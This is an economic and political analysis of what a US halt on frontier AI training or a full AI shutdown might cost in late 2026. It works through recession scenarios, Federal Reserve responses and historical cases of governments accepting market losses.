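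This is a much worse result than Furman's half a point. A 20 percent fall in shares would cost households about $12 trillion and reduce their spending by around 1 percent of GDP, and the lost US construction and equipment might take away a few tenths of a percent more. For growth to fall from above 2 percent to nearly zero, a good part of the remaining damage has to come from uncertainty and more expensive credit, which lead companies outside AI to invest less.

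### A severe halt, worked through

Suppose a government orders a full shutdown and American households lose $20 trillion in shares, about a third of what they own. This loss is somewhat worse than McCluskey's central result for a two-year pause, and the scenario assumes that the panic does not reverse within the year.

The first loss from a halt would be investment. Furman's figure is 0.3 percent of GDP, but it leaves out software and research. Scaling up Redwood's figure gives 1 percent. The midpoint of the two is 0.65 percent, or about $220 billion a year.

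The second is household spending. Chinn uses economists Bigot and Espic's estimate of 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth, which comes to $540 billion on $20 trillion. The example puts all of it in the first year, although households usually take longer to adjust. Bigot and Espic also found that rising share prices accounted for about half of US consumption growth in 2025.

But interest rates also fall, and builders and factories that had been competing with data centers for workers and credit start to recover. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment is 16.1 percent of GDP, or roughly $5.5 trillion. A 3 percent rise in that investment would offset about $160 billion of the losses.

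| | Dollars a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Lost AI investment in the US | −$220 billion | −0.65% |
| Lost household spending | −$540 billion | −1.6% |
| Extra investment in other sectors | +$160 billion | +0.5% |
| Net effect | −$600 billion | −1.75% |

Taking 1.75 points from the OECD's 2.4 percent leaves growth of about 0.6 percent. This estimate leaves out the further spending cuts people make when they lose work. If those added 30 percent to the net loss, growth would be close to zero. A recession is possible even in a year of positive growth. The US economy grew by about 1 percent in 2001 but was in recession for most of the year. A mild recession is therefore more likely than not in this case, even if every bank stays open.

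The next table changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are growth in the first year.

| Assumption | Milder case | Harsher case |
|---|---|---|
| Household losses on shares | $10 trillion: 1.4% | $30 trillion: −0.1% |
| Cut in spending per dollar lost | 2 cents: 1.1% | 4 cents: −0.1% |
| Lost AI investment in the US | 0.3% of GDP: 1.0% | 1% of GDP: 0.3% |
| Other private investment | Rises 6%: 1.1% | Falls 10%: −1.4% |

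Whether a halt would cause a recession depends largely on how much shareholders lose, and the severity of that recession would depend on other private investment. This is by far the largest of these categories, so a modest percentage change in it would outweigh the entire loss of AI investment. It would not necessarily rise. Cheaper electricians and lower interest rates would help a warehouse builder only if a lender would still make the loan and the builder still expected to find a tenant.

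A frontier training halt would do much less damage. Earlier estimates put the fall in the S&P 500 at 17 to 20 percent under middle assumptions, which include some panic. That would cost households about $11 trillion and reduce their spending by 0.9 percent of GDP. If the halt also cut investment by 0.3 percent of GDP, growth would be about 1.2 percent with no recovery in other sectors, or 1.7 percent if other private investment rose by the same 3 percent. Growth would be weak and unemployment would probably rise, but there would be a recession only if something else also went wrong.

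### Why 2008 became a financial crisis and 2001 did not

Americans lost enormous amounts of wealth in both episodes.

| | After the internet boom | After the housing boom |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth lost | $8.3 trillion in US shares, about 80% of GDP | $17 trillion of household wealth, nearly 120% of GDP |
| Main debts involved | Bonds and loans of telecom and other companies | More than $10 trillion of home mortgages |
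| US bank failures | 15 in 2001–2002 | More than 300 in 2008–2010 |
| Fall in GDP from peak to trough | About 0.3% | About 4% |
| Unemployment rate | Rose from 3.9% to 6.3% | Rose from 4.4% to 10% |

The figures for lost wealth come from *After the AI Crash*. They measure somewhat different things, because foreigners owned some of the shares, and the second figure includes houses. Relative to GDP, the loss after 2007 was about one and a half times as large, but the fall in output was more than ten times as large.

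Housing explains some of the difference in output, because people cut their spending more when they lose housing wealth than when they lose share wealth. On Bivens's figures, the reduction in household spending was two to three times as large relative to GDP as the earlier one. That still leaves most of the difference unexplained.

The rest came mainly through lending. Telecom companies defaulted on a lot of debt after 2000, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in US history at the time. But the losses were spread widely, and the banks had enough capital to absorb their share and go on lending for houses and cars. House prices kept rising, and housing investment grew as interest rates fell. In 2008, banks and investment firms were among the biggest losers. When they could no longer get short-term loans, they stopped lending even to companies that had nothing to do with housing.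 Private investment fell by about a quarter. People who lost their jobs then missed their mortgage payments, which caused a second round of losses for the banks.

Bernstein, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, drew the same contrast in an October interview on Connecticut Public (2025). He said unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points after the internet bubble burst, while the bursting of the housing bubble shut down credit markets around the world. By November 2026 he was more worried about AI, because companies had started to borrow much more. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), dates the change to late 2025, when AI companies' capital expenditure began to exceed the cash from their operations.

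A full shutdown would resemble the 2008 crisis in that spreading out investments would offer little protection. Before that crisis, many investors thought pools of mortgages from different parts of the country were safe because house prices would not fall everywhere at once. Lenders to AI data centers can likewise spread their money among many buildings and tenants, but a shutdown would stop the tenants' income on the same day.

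The amounts are much smaller, though. If lenders lost 40 percent of the $1.15 trillion of AI debt that Morgan Stanley projected through 2028, they would lose $460 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. If the debt were twice as large, the loss would be 2.7 percent of GDP. In April 2009 the IMF estimated that losses on loans and securities originating in the United States would reach $2.7 trillion, nearly 19 percent of US GDP at the time.

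A halt alone is therefore unlikely to cause a financial crisis, and a training halt is very unlikely to. Bivens writes in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that if AI spending did reverse quickly, the best remedy would be the standard response to a recession, in which the government spends more and the central bank cuts interest rates.

Fast growth before a shock offers little protection against a recession. Baker points out that the economy grew by more than 3.9 percent a year between 1995 and early 2001, well above today's forecasts, but the end of the internet boom still caused a recession.

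### What the Federal Reserve could do in December 2026

The Federal Reserve has usually cut interest rates when share prices fell. Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since 1994 a 10 percent fall in the stock market has predicted a cut of 32 basis points in the Fed's interest rate, according to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*. They link the cuts to the Fed's growth expectations, which it tends to lower when shares fall. If the pattern held for larger falls, the Fed would cut rates by about a percentage point after a drop of a third.

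When the S&P 500 fell almost 12 percent in the autumn of 2026, investors still expected the Fed's next move to be a rate increase. Inflation was above the Fed's target, and after the October figures there was talk of a larger rate rise than usual in December. The OECD expects a quarter-point rise in December and another early in 2027, with modest cuts only in 2028, according to Yicai.

A halt would weaken the case for those increases, because the buildout is one of the reasons for them. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the president of the New York Fed said in November that AI spending was pushing the central bank toward tighter policy. If data center builders stopped competing for electricians and memory chips, and households spent less, prices would be under less pressure. The Fed could first cancel the planned increases and then begin to cut rates.

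Other causes of inflation would remain. The IMF's forecasts for 2026 assume oil prices about 41 percent higher than the year before because of the disruption in the Gulf. If that kept inflation high, the Fed might cut rates later or by less than it did in 2001, when it lowered its rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent within a year. Rate cuts also take many months to affect spending. In the worked example, other private investment could rise by 3 percent in a year only if lower rates worked quickly.

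Lower interest rates wouldn't restore the value of AI companies. Krugman's *Warning* explains why they did so little for technology shares after 2000. Rates matter most for assets that earn money far in the future. A dollar due in 20 years is worth 31 cents today at 6 percent interest and 82 cents at 1 percent, while a dollar due in three years rises only from 84 cents to 97. Chips and software become obsolete within a few years, so lower rates help them much less than they help a house. Lower rates would help even less in a halt, because they can't make a product profitable if selling it is illegal.

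Lower interest rates could help housing the most, and builders have plenty of room to recover after almost two years of decline. But mortgage rates follow the yields on long-term government bonds, which were high partly because investors worried about government debt. The Fed sets only short-term rates, so a full-point cut might lower mortgage rates only slightly.

High inflation would not stop the Fed from containing a financial panic, though it might keep the Fed from doing much for people who had lost their jobs. The Fed can lend to solvent banks that are short of cash, or buy government bonds to steady the market, without lowering its main interest rate. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it set up an emergency lending program for banks and ten days later raised rates by a quarter point to fight inflation.

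That would leave more for Congress to do, and the three economists disagreed about what to expect. Krugman thought that if a bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any response. Furman would not predict what Trump would do, since Trump had spent heavily during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus checks. Bernstein pointed out that the budget deficit was already more than 6 percent of GDP. A government that ordered the halt would at least know in advance when it would need the money.

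### Taiwan and South Korea

Imports protect the American economy by shifting some of the loss to the countries that export AI equipment. Redwood expects even a slowdown in AI investment to cut growth in 2027 by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan and about 1 point in South Korea, with a further drag in 2028. The effect on Taiwan is ten times her estimate for the United States. Neil Shearing, the chief economist of Capital Economics, adds that American factories made more of the equipment in the internet boom, so the United States bore a larger share of the damage when it ended.

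A halt could be far worse for Taiwan and South Korea than for the United States. Furman's figures imply that the United States buys about $330 billion of equipment a year from abroad because of the AI boom. If a third of that came from Taiwan, it would equal about a tenth of Taiwan's roughly $1 trillion economy. Some of that money goes to suppliers in other countries, so Taiwan's loss would be smaller, but losing even half of it would be enough to cause a deep recession. South Korea's economy is larger and more varied, but AI demand for memory chips produced much of its recent export boom.

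These losses would affect the United States only slightly, through lower exports and lower profits at American companies that sell in Asia. A US government that counted only domestic costs would therefore leave out a large part of a halt's effects.

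## Do governments give way when markets fall?

On September 29, 2008, the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion plan to rescue the banks. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. The claim that no government would halt frontier AI assumes that politicians generally give way like this when markets fall. But the loss they would have to accept to halt frontier training would probably fall short of a recession.

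### Why falling markets worry politicians

If a government ordered a halt, share prices would fall within minutes, and everyone would know who was responsible. If the halt prevented a disaster, nobody could prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Politicians have the same problem with natural disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

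The losses from a halt would also fall heavily on a few companies and their investors, who have the money and the motive to fight it. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI division, spent at least $474 million backing Republicans in the 2026 midterms, $224 million of it in Texas, according to CNBC figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Nearly everyone might benefit from a halt, but few would make it their main political cause.

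Businesses can influence policy without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that investors who dislike a policy invest less, each for their own reasons, and that when unemployment rises as a result, politicians back down to keep their own jobs.

Some politicians add to the pressure by treating share prices as a measure of their own performance. Trump claimed credit for the conditions behind the rally on the day after the midterms. When shares plunged a day later, he told voters "you only have yourselves to blame" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*). A president who talks about the market this way has a strong reason to avoid causing a fall that he can't blame on someone else.

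Finally, companies and lenders that expect a rescue take bigger risks. They borrow more, so a halt would cause larger losses, which gives the government more reason to avoid a halt or to pay for the damage.

### The tariff retreat of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from most countries and much higher rates on dozens of them. The S&P 500 lost 12 percent over the next four trading days. During that decline, Trump compared the policy to medicine the country had to take. But on April 9, hours after the higher rates took effect, he suspended most of them for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5 percent that day.

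The bond market, rather than share prices, may have changed Trump's mind. Investors were also selling government bonds, and the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds rose from about 4 percent to about 4.5 percent that week. Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "queasy". Rising yields are harder for a government to ignore than falling share prices because they raise its borrowing costs and make mortgages more expensive. A bond sell-off had a similar effect in Britain in 2022, when Liz Truss's government abandoned most of its planned tax cuts within a month of announcing them.

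Trump also retreated only partly, dropping the parts of the policy that most alarmed investors and keeping much of the rest. He left the 10 percent tariff in place and raised the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, then cut it to 30 percent in May after talks with Beijing. Average US tariffs remained far higher than they had been for decades, but the S&P 500 was at a record again by late June.

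A government that ordered a full shutdown might retreat in the same way, by letting existing models run again while keeping the ban on training new ones. It might face less pressure from the bond market than Trump did in 2025, since Treasury yields fell on the worst days of November 2026, but a larger crash could still push yields up.

### The order on testing AI models

On May 21, 2026, Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI while technology executives were traveling to Washington for the signing. The order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had all called the president to object.

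Trump publicly explained that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks objected that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system, delay new models, and be easy for a later administration to make compulsory. Delays would cost AI companies money, so his case was partly economic. But Sacks also believes that regulation would help China catch up, and both arguments lead to the same advice. Kahn does not mention any warning that the order would hurt growth or share prices.

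This makes the episode weak evidence that markets control policy. Voluntary tests would have cost the economy very little, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported them. The order also matched public opinion. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The episode is better evidence that a few people with access to the president can stop a cheap and popular policy, and they would presumably fight much harder against an expensive one.

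However, Kahn cites press reports that around the same time, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, because of national security concerns. The cost of restricting a leading AI company's sales was small compared with that of a halt, but officials accepted it because they could identify a specific danger.

### The argument over a federal backstop

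The most public dispute about a rescue began on November 5, 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its infrastructure. She said a federal guarantee could make borrowing cheaper. After an immediate backlash, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

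Sacks responded the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. The country had at least five major developers, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had sought another form of public support when it asked the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers.

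Nobody needed a bailout in November 2025, so it was easy to refuse one. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Sacks's reasoning also applies only when one company fails while its competitors survive. A halt would hit every frontier developer at once, so no competitor could take over the lost business. The government would be under great pressure to help the developers' lenders, even if it had ruled out a bailout. A government willing to help them could also order a halt with less fear of a financial crisis.

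### What politicians did after the November sell-off

Many Americans opposed data centers in 2026, during the AI investment boom. In August, 51 percent said new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent said they were good, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found in September that 65 percent opposed one in their own community. Among Republicans, 52 percent were opposed and 18 percent were in favor.

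Data centers are unusual because their harms are easier to see than their benefits. Neighbors notice the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills, while the gains go mostly to distant shareholders. Neither opponents nor supporters of a frontier training halt could count on the same anger. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which only 29 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement would accept a data center within 10 miles of their home. But nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent preferred a pause.

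About a quarter of planned US AI capacity is in Texas, so the state had a lot to lose from a moratorium. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called Texas the epicenter of AI development. On August 3, 2026, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state grid, and on September 21 he told regulators to issue them no permits until audits of the grid and water supply were complete. These dates come from The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Abbott had courted the industry, but within a year he turned against new projects. An election was approaching, and no market crash had forced him to change course.

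His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, went further and promised to stop all approvals until the legislature required data centers to use union labor and prove that households would not pay more for water or electricity. She won on November 3.

On November 5, as AI shares plunged, Hinojosa told CNN that her policies were pro-business and that she was "not ruling data centers out", according to MarketWatch's *What the governor-elect of Texas* (2026). But she insisted on stopping until new protections were in place. Her tone was gentler than during the campaign, when she had said data center development "stops when I'm governor", but her policy was still the one she had proposed in July, a pause that ends when the state passes new laws. On November 11, EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) still described her as seeking a pause.

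She will face her first real choice after she takes office on January 19, 2027, when she will have to decide how strictly to apply the pause to projects that companies have already started. Landowners, suppliers and local officials will be asking for exceptions. Democrats will control the Texas House, which should make it easier to pass the laws she wants and end the pause.

**Congress.** National politicians didn't retreat either. In the week after the first sell-off, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium on data centers and urged his party to act before it lost its majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes this as a response to Republican losses at the polls. Hawley evidently thought it was politically riskier to ignore voters than to upset investors, but he had long been an AI skeptic, so he is not typical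 of his party.

On November 17, during the losing streak that took the S&P 500 into a correction, current and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. They support a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced earlier in the year, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. In early December Democrats were still arguing that AI's rapid growth demanded action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

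For now, supporters risk little by taking these positions. Trump has said he is prepared to veto bills from the new Democratic majority, so a member of Congress can vote for a moratorium without having to live with the consequences. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, warns against confusing politicians who want the industry to pay its own costs with the much smaller group who would stop construction nationwide.

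State moratoriums are a better test because governors can impose some of them without the federal government. New York adopted a one-year pause in July, and Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported industry fears that other Democrats would copy it. Voters in several states then elected governors who had promised to do the same. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Michael Thomas (2026) of Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, expects pauses in some of the largest markets but does not expect the boom to end.

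### Who took the blame?

Trump blamed the Democrats for the sell-off. On November 5 he wrote that people's 401(k)s had fallen because of the election, and on November 22 he claimed that the market had lost more than $6 trillion since the Democrats' win. Raw Story's *'It will only get worse'* (2026) points out that the Democrats would not take control of Congress until January. His figure was roughly right, but the election explains only part of the decline.

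Conservative commentators made similar accusations. The Patriot Post's *Data Center Opposition Leads to Stock Market Selloff* (2026) said Democrats had taken "a hammer and sickle to your money", but admitted that a sizable majority of Americans didn't want data centers nearby. That opposition makes it harder to turn voters against the restrictions by blaming Democrats, especially since many Republicans had voted for the restrictions too.

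Trump did not go easier on technology companies because share prices were falling. On November 20, the day the S&P 500 closed in a correction, he defended data centers but threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that built them abroad (Rosenberg, 2026, *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*). The threat made hyperscalers' position worse, because they had been considering foreign sites to avoid state limits.

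The politicians who had promised limits held firm through a 12 percent fall from the market's record high, but they faced only part of the pressure that a halt would create. Credit was still available, few people had lost jobs, and share prices soon began to recover. A governor who had to defend a moratorium for a year to laid-off construction workers might give way.

### Losses that governments chose to accept

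The tariff and bank rescue episodes were quick retreats. Other governments have kept to a policy through much larger falls.

| Policy | Fall in share prices | Time until the government eased or reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the US bank rescue, 2008 | 9% in a day | Four days |
| US tariffs, 2025 | 12% in four trading days | Seven days |
| US disinflation, 1979–1982 | 27% from late 1980 to August 1982 | Nearly three years, with a brief easing in 1980 |
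| US closures, 2020 | 34% in five weeks | One to three months in most states |
| China's curbs on technology companies, from 2020 | About two-thirds from early 2021 to March 2022 | About 16 months |

The two fastest retreats followed the two smallest falls. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, and some of the falls had other causes as well, but these cases make it hard to argue that a large enough fall will always make a government give way. In both quick retreats, trouble had spread to lending or government bonds, and politicians could end the policy with a single vote or announcement. In the other three cases, the government was trying to deal with something it considered worse than a falling market.

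**The Federal Reserve, 1979–1982.** When Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, inflation was above 11 percent and rising. The Fed restricted the money supply and let its main interest rate climb to about 19 percent by mid-1981. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. In protest, farmers drove tractors to the Fed's headquarters and house builders mailed it pieces of lumber. By the end of 1982, inflation had fallen below 4 percent.

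Volcker could do this because presidents can't fire a Fed chair over a disagreement about interest rates, and because people saw the inflation he was fighting every time they went shopping. President Reagan also broadly supported him. Even so, the Fed gave way twice. It cut rates sharply in the spring of 1980 after the economy shrank, then had to raise them again. By the summer of 1982 it had tolerated falling share prices and a deep recession. It began to ease that summer, with unemployment still rising, partly because a failed Oklahoma bank and Mexico's debt crisis threatened the banking system.

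No American agency has both Fed-like independence and a legal duty to stop dangerous AI development. Congress could create one, but it would have to do so before the losses began, and companies would fight the law. The danger from AI is also less visible than inflation. A halt would therefore lack both conditions that protected Volcker, unless an accident made the danger obvious.

State governments closed businesses and schools in March 2020, and US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April. Economic output fell about 8 percent in one quarter. Trump worried that the closures would do more harm than the virus and hoped to reopen the country by Easter, April 12. But after advisers showed him projections of up to 2.2 million deaths without any precautions, he extended the federal guidelines to the end of April.

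People accepted the closures because they could see hospitals filling up, expected the measures to be brief, and received money from the government. Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in aid in late March. Much of the economic loss would have happened without the orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that consumer visits to businesses fell by 60 percent and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that drop.

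A halt after a serious AI accident might have similar support. Some companies might stop using advanced models voluntarily, and the government could argue that it was making official what customers already wanted. A precautionary halt would be different because customers would still want the product and most people would have seen no harm. But it would be much cheaper. Even the full shutdown in the earlier example would cost 1.75 percent of GDP over a year, before second-round effects, while GDP fell by about 8 percent in one quarter of 2020.

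**China from 2020.** In August 2020 China limited borrowing by property developers, even though property and related industries made up about a quarter of its economy. In November it blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Over the next year it fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion, banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and limited children to three hours of online games a week. Evergrande, a very large property developer, defaulted in December 2021.

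China's leader, Xi Jinping, didn't have to worry about losing an election, and he considered excessive debt and powerful private companies a danger to the country and to the Communist Party. The state also owned the largest banks, so it could tell them to keep lending and make a sudden run less likely. But even his government changed course. In March 2022 it promised to support markets and soon finish its campaign against technology companies, and an index of their shares in Hong Kong rose 22 percent in a day. Late that year, with home sales and building still falling, it also began to support property developers.

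An American president could not control banks, courts or the press in this way, so China's experience is weak evidence about whether Washington could keep a halt in place. It is more relevant to an international agreement. Trump's main objection to slowing down has been that China would pull ahead, and China has shown that it can accept heavy losses in technology shares for a political goal. China may still refuse to halt AI for strategic reasons, but probably not from fear of a market crash alone.

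Governments therefore do sometimes knowingly cause large losses, but a US government still seems unlikely to endanger lending to prevent a harm that most voters can't yet see. That reluctance would be a serious obstacle to a precautionary full shutdown. It would be a much smaller obstacle to a frontier training halt, which is very unlikely to cause a financial crisis, or to a data center moratorium, whose supporters can point to harms that voters already notice.

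### Could AI workers use this dependence?

In *Can the AI Folks Save Democracy?*, Dean Baker suggests that AI researchers could use the economy's dependence on AI against the Trump administration. He proposes that a substantial number of top researchers leave the big AI companies to take time off or work in another field. He wants to weaken Trump, whom he considers a threat to democracy, and does not discuss AI safety.

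He reasons that investors value these companies partly for the researchers they have recruited at great expense, so the companies' shares would plummet if those researchers left en masse. US shares had gained nearly $30 trillion in five years. If each dollar of that gain added 2 to 3 cents to annual spending, it was supporting $600 billion to $900 billion of consumption a year, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Losing much of that consumption could cause a recession.

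The political part of Baker's argument depends on swing voters. He estimates that about 25 percent of the electorate will support Trump whatever happens and about 50 percent oppose him. The remaining 25 percent or so may dislike him but tolerate him while their 401(k)s are growing. If they turned against him, Republicans in Congress would worry about their own careers and restrain him. Baker doesn't think the researchers would harm the economy, because he believes AI is a bubble that will burst anyway and that a later burst would be more painful.

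AI workers have shown that threatening to leave can be powerful. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to bring him back. But those employees wanted to keep a chief executive under whom their shares were gaining value, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, whereas Baker is asking researchers to make their own shares worth less. Each researcher would also have a reason to let others quit first, since one departure changes little and a competitor would hire anyone who stayed in the field. More than 1,100 lab employees signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI, but signing a petition is far easier than giving up a job.

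Baker might also be wrong about who would get the blame. When shares fell in November 2026, Trump immediately accused his opponents, although they had only won an election and no new law had passed. Researchers who announced that they were quitting to bring down the market would be much easier to blame, and savers who had lost money might agree with him.

Researchers who wanted a halt could borrow Baker's plan and threaten to leave unless the government restricted frontier training. Their departure would itself slow frontier development, at least for a while, so they would get part of what they wanted even if the government refused. But the threat would sway only politicians who feared a market crash. Those politicians would also fear what a halt might do to share prices, so the researchers would have to convince them that losing the staff would be worse.

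## Does waiting make a halt costlier, and can the cost be reduced?

A halt that the United States could afford in late 2026 might cost much more in 2028. Forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend $1 trillion or more in 2027, partly with borrowed money, and more businesses will have built AI into their daily work by then. If the cost keeps rising, it may eventually reach a point where no government would accept it. AI's share of the economy seems an obvious measure of how close that point is.

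Economic weight would work as a marker only if it measured what a halt would cost and stayed high once it had risen. But it often falls again. Technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 in March 2000 and only about 15 percent two and a half years later. Someone who had decided at the peak that the country could not withstand losing that value would have been wrong, because its loss was followed by only a mild recession.

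### Four indicators

| Indicator | Level in late 2026 | Direction | How fast it could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in data centers and their equipment | 2.5% of GDP, of which about 0.3% is extra US production due to AI | Rising | Within a year or two |
| AI's share of the S&P 500 | 40–49% by broad counts | Up over several years, down in November | Within days |
| AI debt held by fragile lenders | Unknown | Probably rising | Over years, or suddenly through defaults |
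| Output that relies on running models | Small and hard to measure | Rising | Slowly, and at a cost |

Investment is the easiest of these to track. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe public data for tracking it, including construction figures, computer purchases and company filings. They warn that hyperscalers' capex includes spending unrelated to AI, and that it may increasingly understate the buildout as the companies lease more of their data centers.

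The cost of a halt depends more on the level of AI investment than on its contribution to growth, the number Sacks used. If companies spent as much in 2028 as in 2027, their investment would add about nothing to growth in 2028, but a halt that year would remove more spending than a halt today. The argument based on growth figures could therefore disappear when the most spending was at stake.

AI's share of the stock market is a poor indicator because it changes so quickly. It also rises when other stocks fall, even if nobody has more money in AI. The dollar value of households' AI stocks would be a better indicator, since it determines how much a crash would cut spending.

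Debt is slower to fall, because a loan lasts until the borrower repays it or defaults. J.P. Morgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). It also expects them to raise $65 billion through loans and bonds for weaker borrowers and $25 billion to $35 billion through securities backed by assets such as data centers. These two riskier categories would be less than a fifth of the total, but the figures leave out most private credit, where it is hardest to find out who would bear a loss. Even the Federal Reserve didn't know who was financing the boom, according to an August commentary in Fortune (2026). There are also hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease commitments that will not appear on balance sheets for years, according to Liberty Street Economics.

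Output that relies on running models is the hardest to measure. The Census Bureau asks companies every two weeks whether they have used AI, but its survey counts a company that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that could not serve its customers without AI. Soto and colleagues find that the share of companies using AI is rising, especially among large companies, but that their use remains shallow. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a Bank of England estimate that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. If the American figure is similar, AI has raised output per hour by perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 percent so far.

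Service outages could provide a more direct measure. When a large AI provider goes down for half a day, its customers find out which work stops and which only slows. Regulators could collect this information from banks, hospitals and utilities. A short outage would understate some costs of a long shutdown, because people can postpone a task for an afternoon. It would overstate others, because people have no time to arrange a substitute.

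The four indicators can show whether a halt is becoming more costly, but no level of any of them would make a halt impossible. The cost governments will accept depends on the danger they see. In 2020 they accepted an 8 percent fall in output in one quarter because they feared something worse.

### Dependence on building and dependence on use

A town can depend on a new bridge in two ways. During construction, builders fill the hotels and restaurants, and that income ends when the bridge is finished, whether or not anyone is allowed to cross. Once the bridge opens, people take jobs on the other side of the river and the town closes its ferry, so closing the bridge does more harm the longer it has been open.

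The economy depends on AI investment only while the buildout lasts, and waiting raises the cost of a halt only if spending keeps growing. Furman also simulated this case. If above-trend spending grows by another half a percent of GDP each year, the buildout will be raising GDP by about 0.7 percent at the end of 2028, compared with 0.3 percent now. Unemployment would be about 0.35 percentage points lower than without the buildout. Two years of rapid spending growth would therefore add 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $140 billion a year in today's economy, to the output that a complete stop would put at risk. That added cost is real, but on its own it is too small to make an otherwise feasible halt impossible.

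Dependence on AI in daily production becomes harder to reverse over time. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with a model can't get them back in a week, and after several years some of them will have retired or moved to other work. A company's spending on AI is a poor measure of this dependence. A hospital, for example, spends a small part of its budget on electricity but could hardly operate without it.

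This second kind of dependence matters mainly for a full shutdown. A frontier training halt would leave existing models running, and heavier use of those models would create more work for the chips no longer needed for training. Waiting could therefore make a full shutdown much more expensive but have little effect on the cost of a training halt, at least relative to the size of the industry.

MacCarthy and Klaus think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Their evidence is that Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. If they are right, a training halt would spare most AI revenue. But Fable 5's share may have leveled off because customers find it too expensive. Developers often use what they learn from their largest models to make cheaper ones, so a halt could reduce the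 supply of good, cheap models a year or two later.

To keep a full shutdown affordable, a government could require essential services to maintain a way of working without AI. The European Union already makes banks and insurers plan for the loss of a critical technology supplier. These fallbacks are expensive because staff have to practice procedures they rarely use. They would be easiest to justify for services whose failure could kill people or stop payments, and those services would need them anyway in case of a cyberattack.

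### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters expect investment to grow strongly in 2027 and much more slowly in 2028. The forecasts below come from 央广网, 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026), and Colliander's *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (2026). They cover somewhat different companies and kinds of spending.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth slows sharply, perhaps to zero, by early in the year |
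| Goldman Sachs | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | Growth of 12% |
| UBS, in July 2026 | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| Entext | Up about 25% | – |
| Capital Economics | Slower growth, to $1 trillion or more | Down about 10% |

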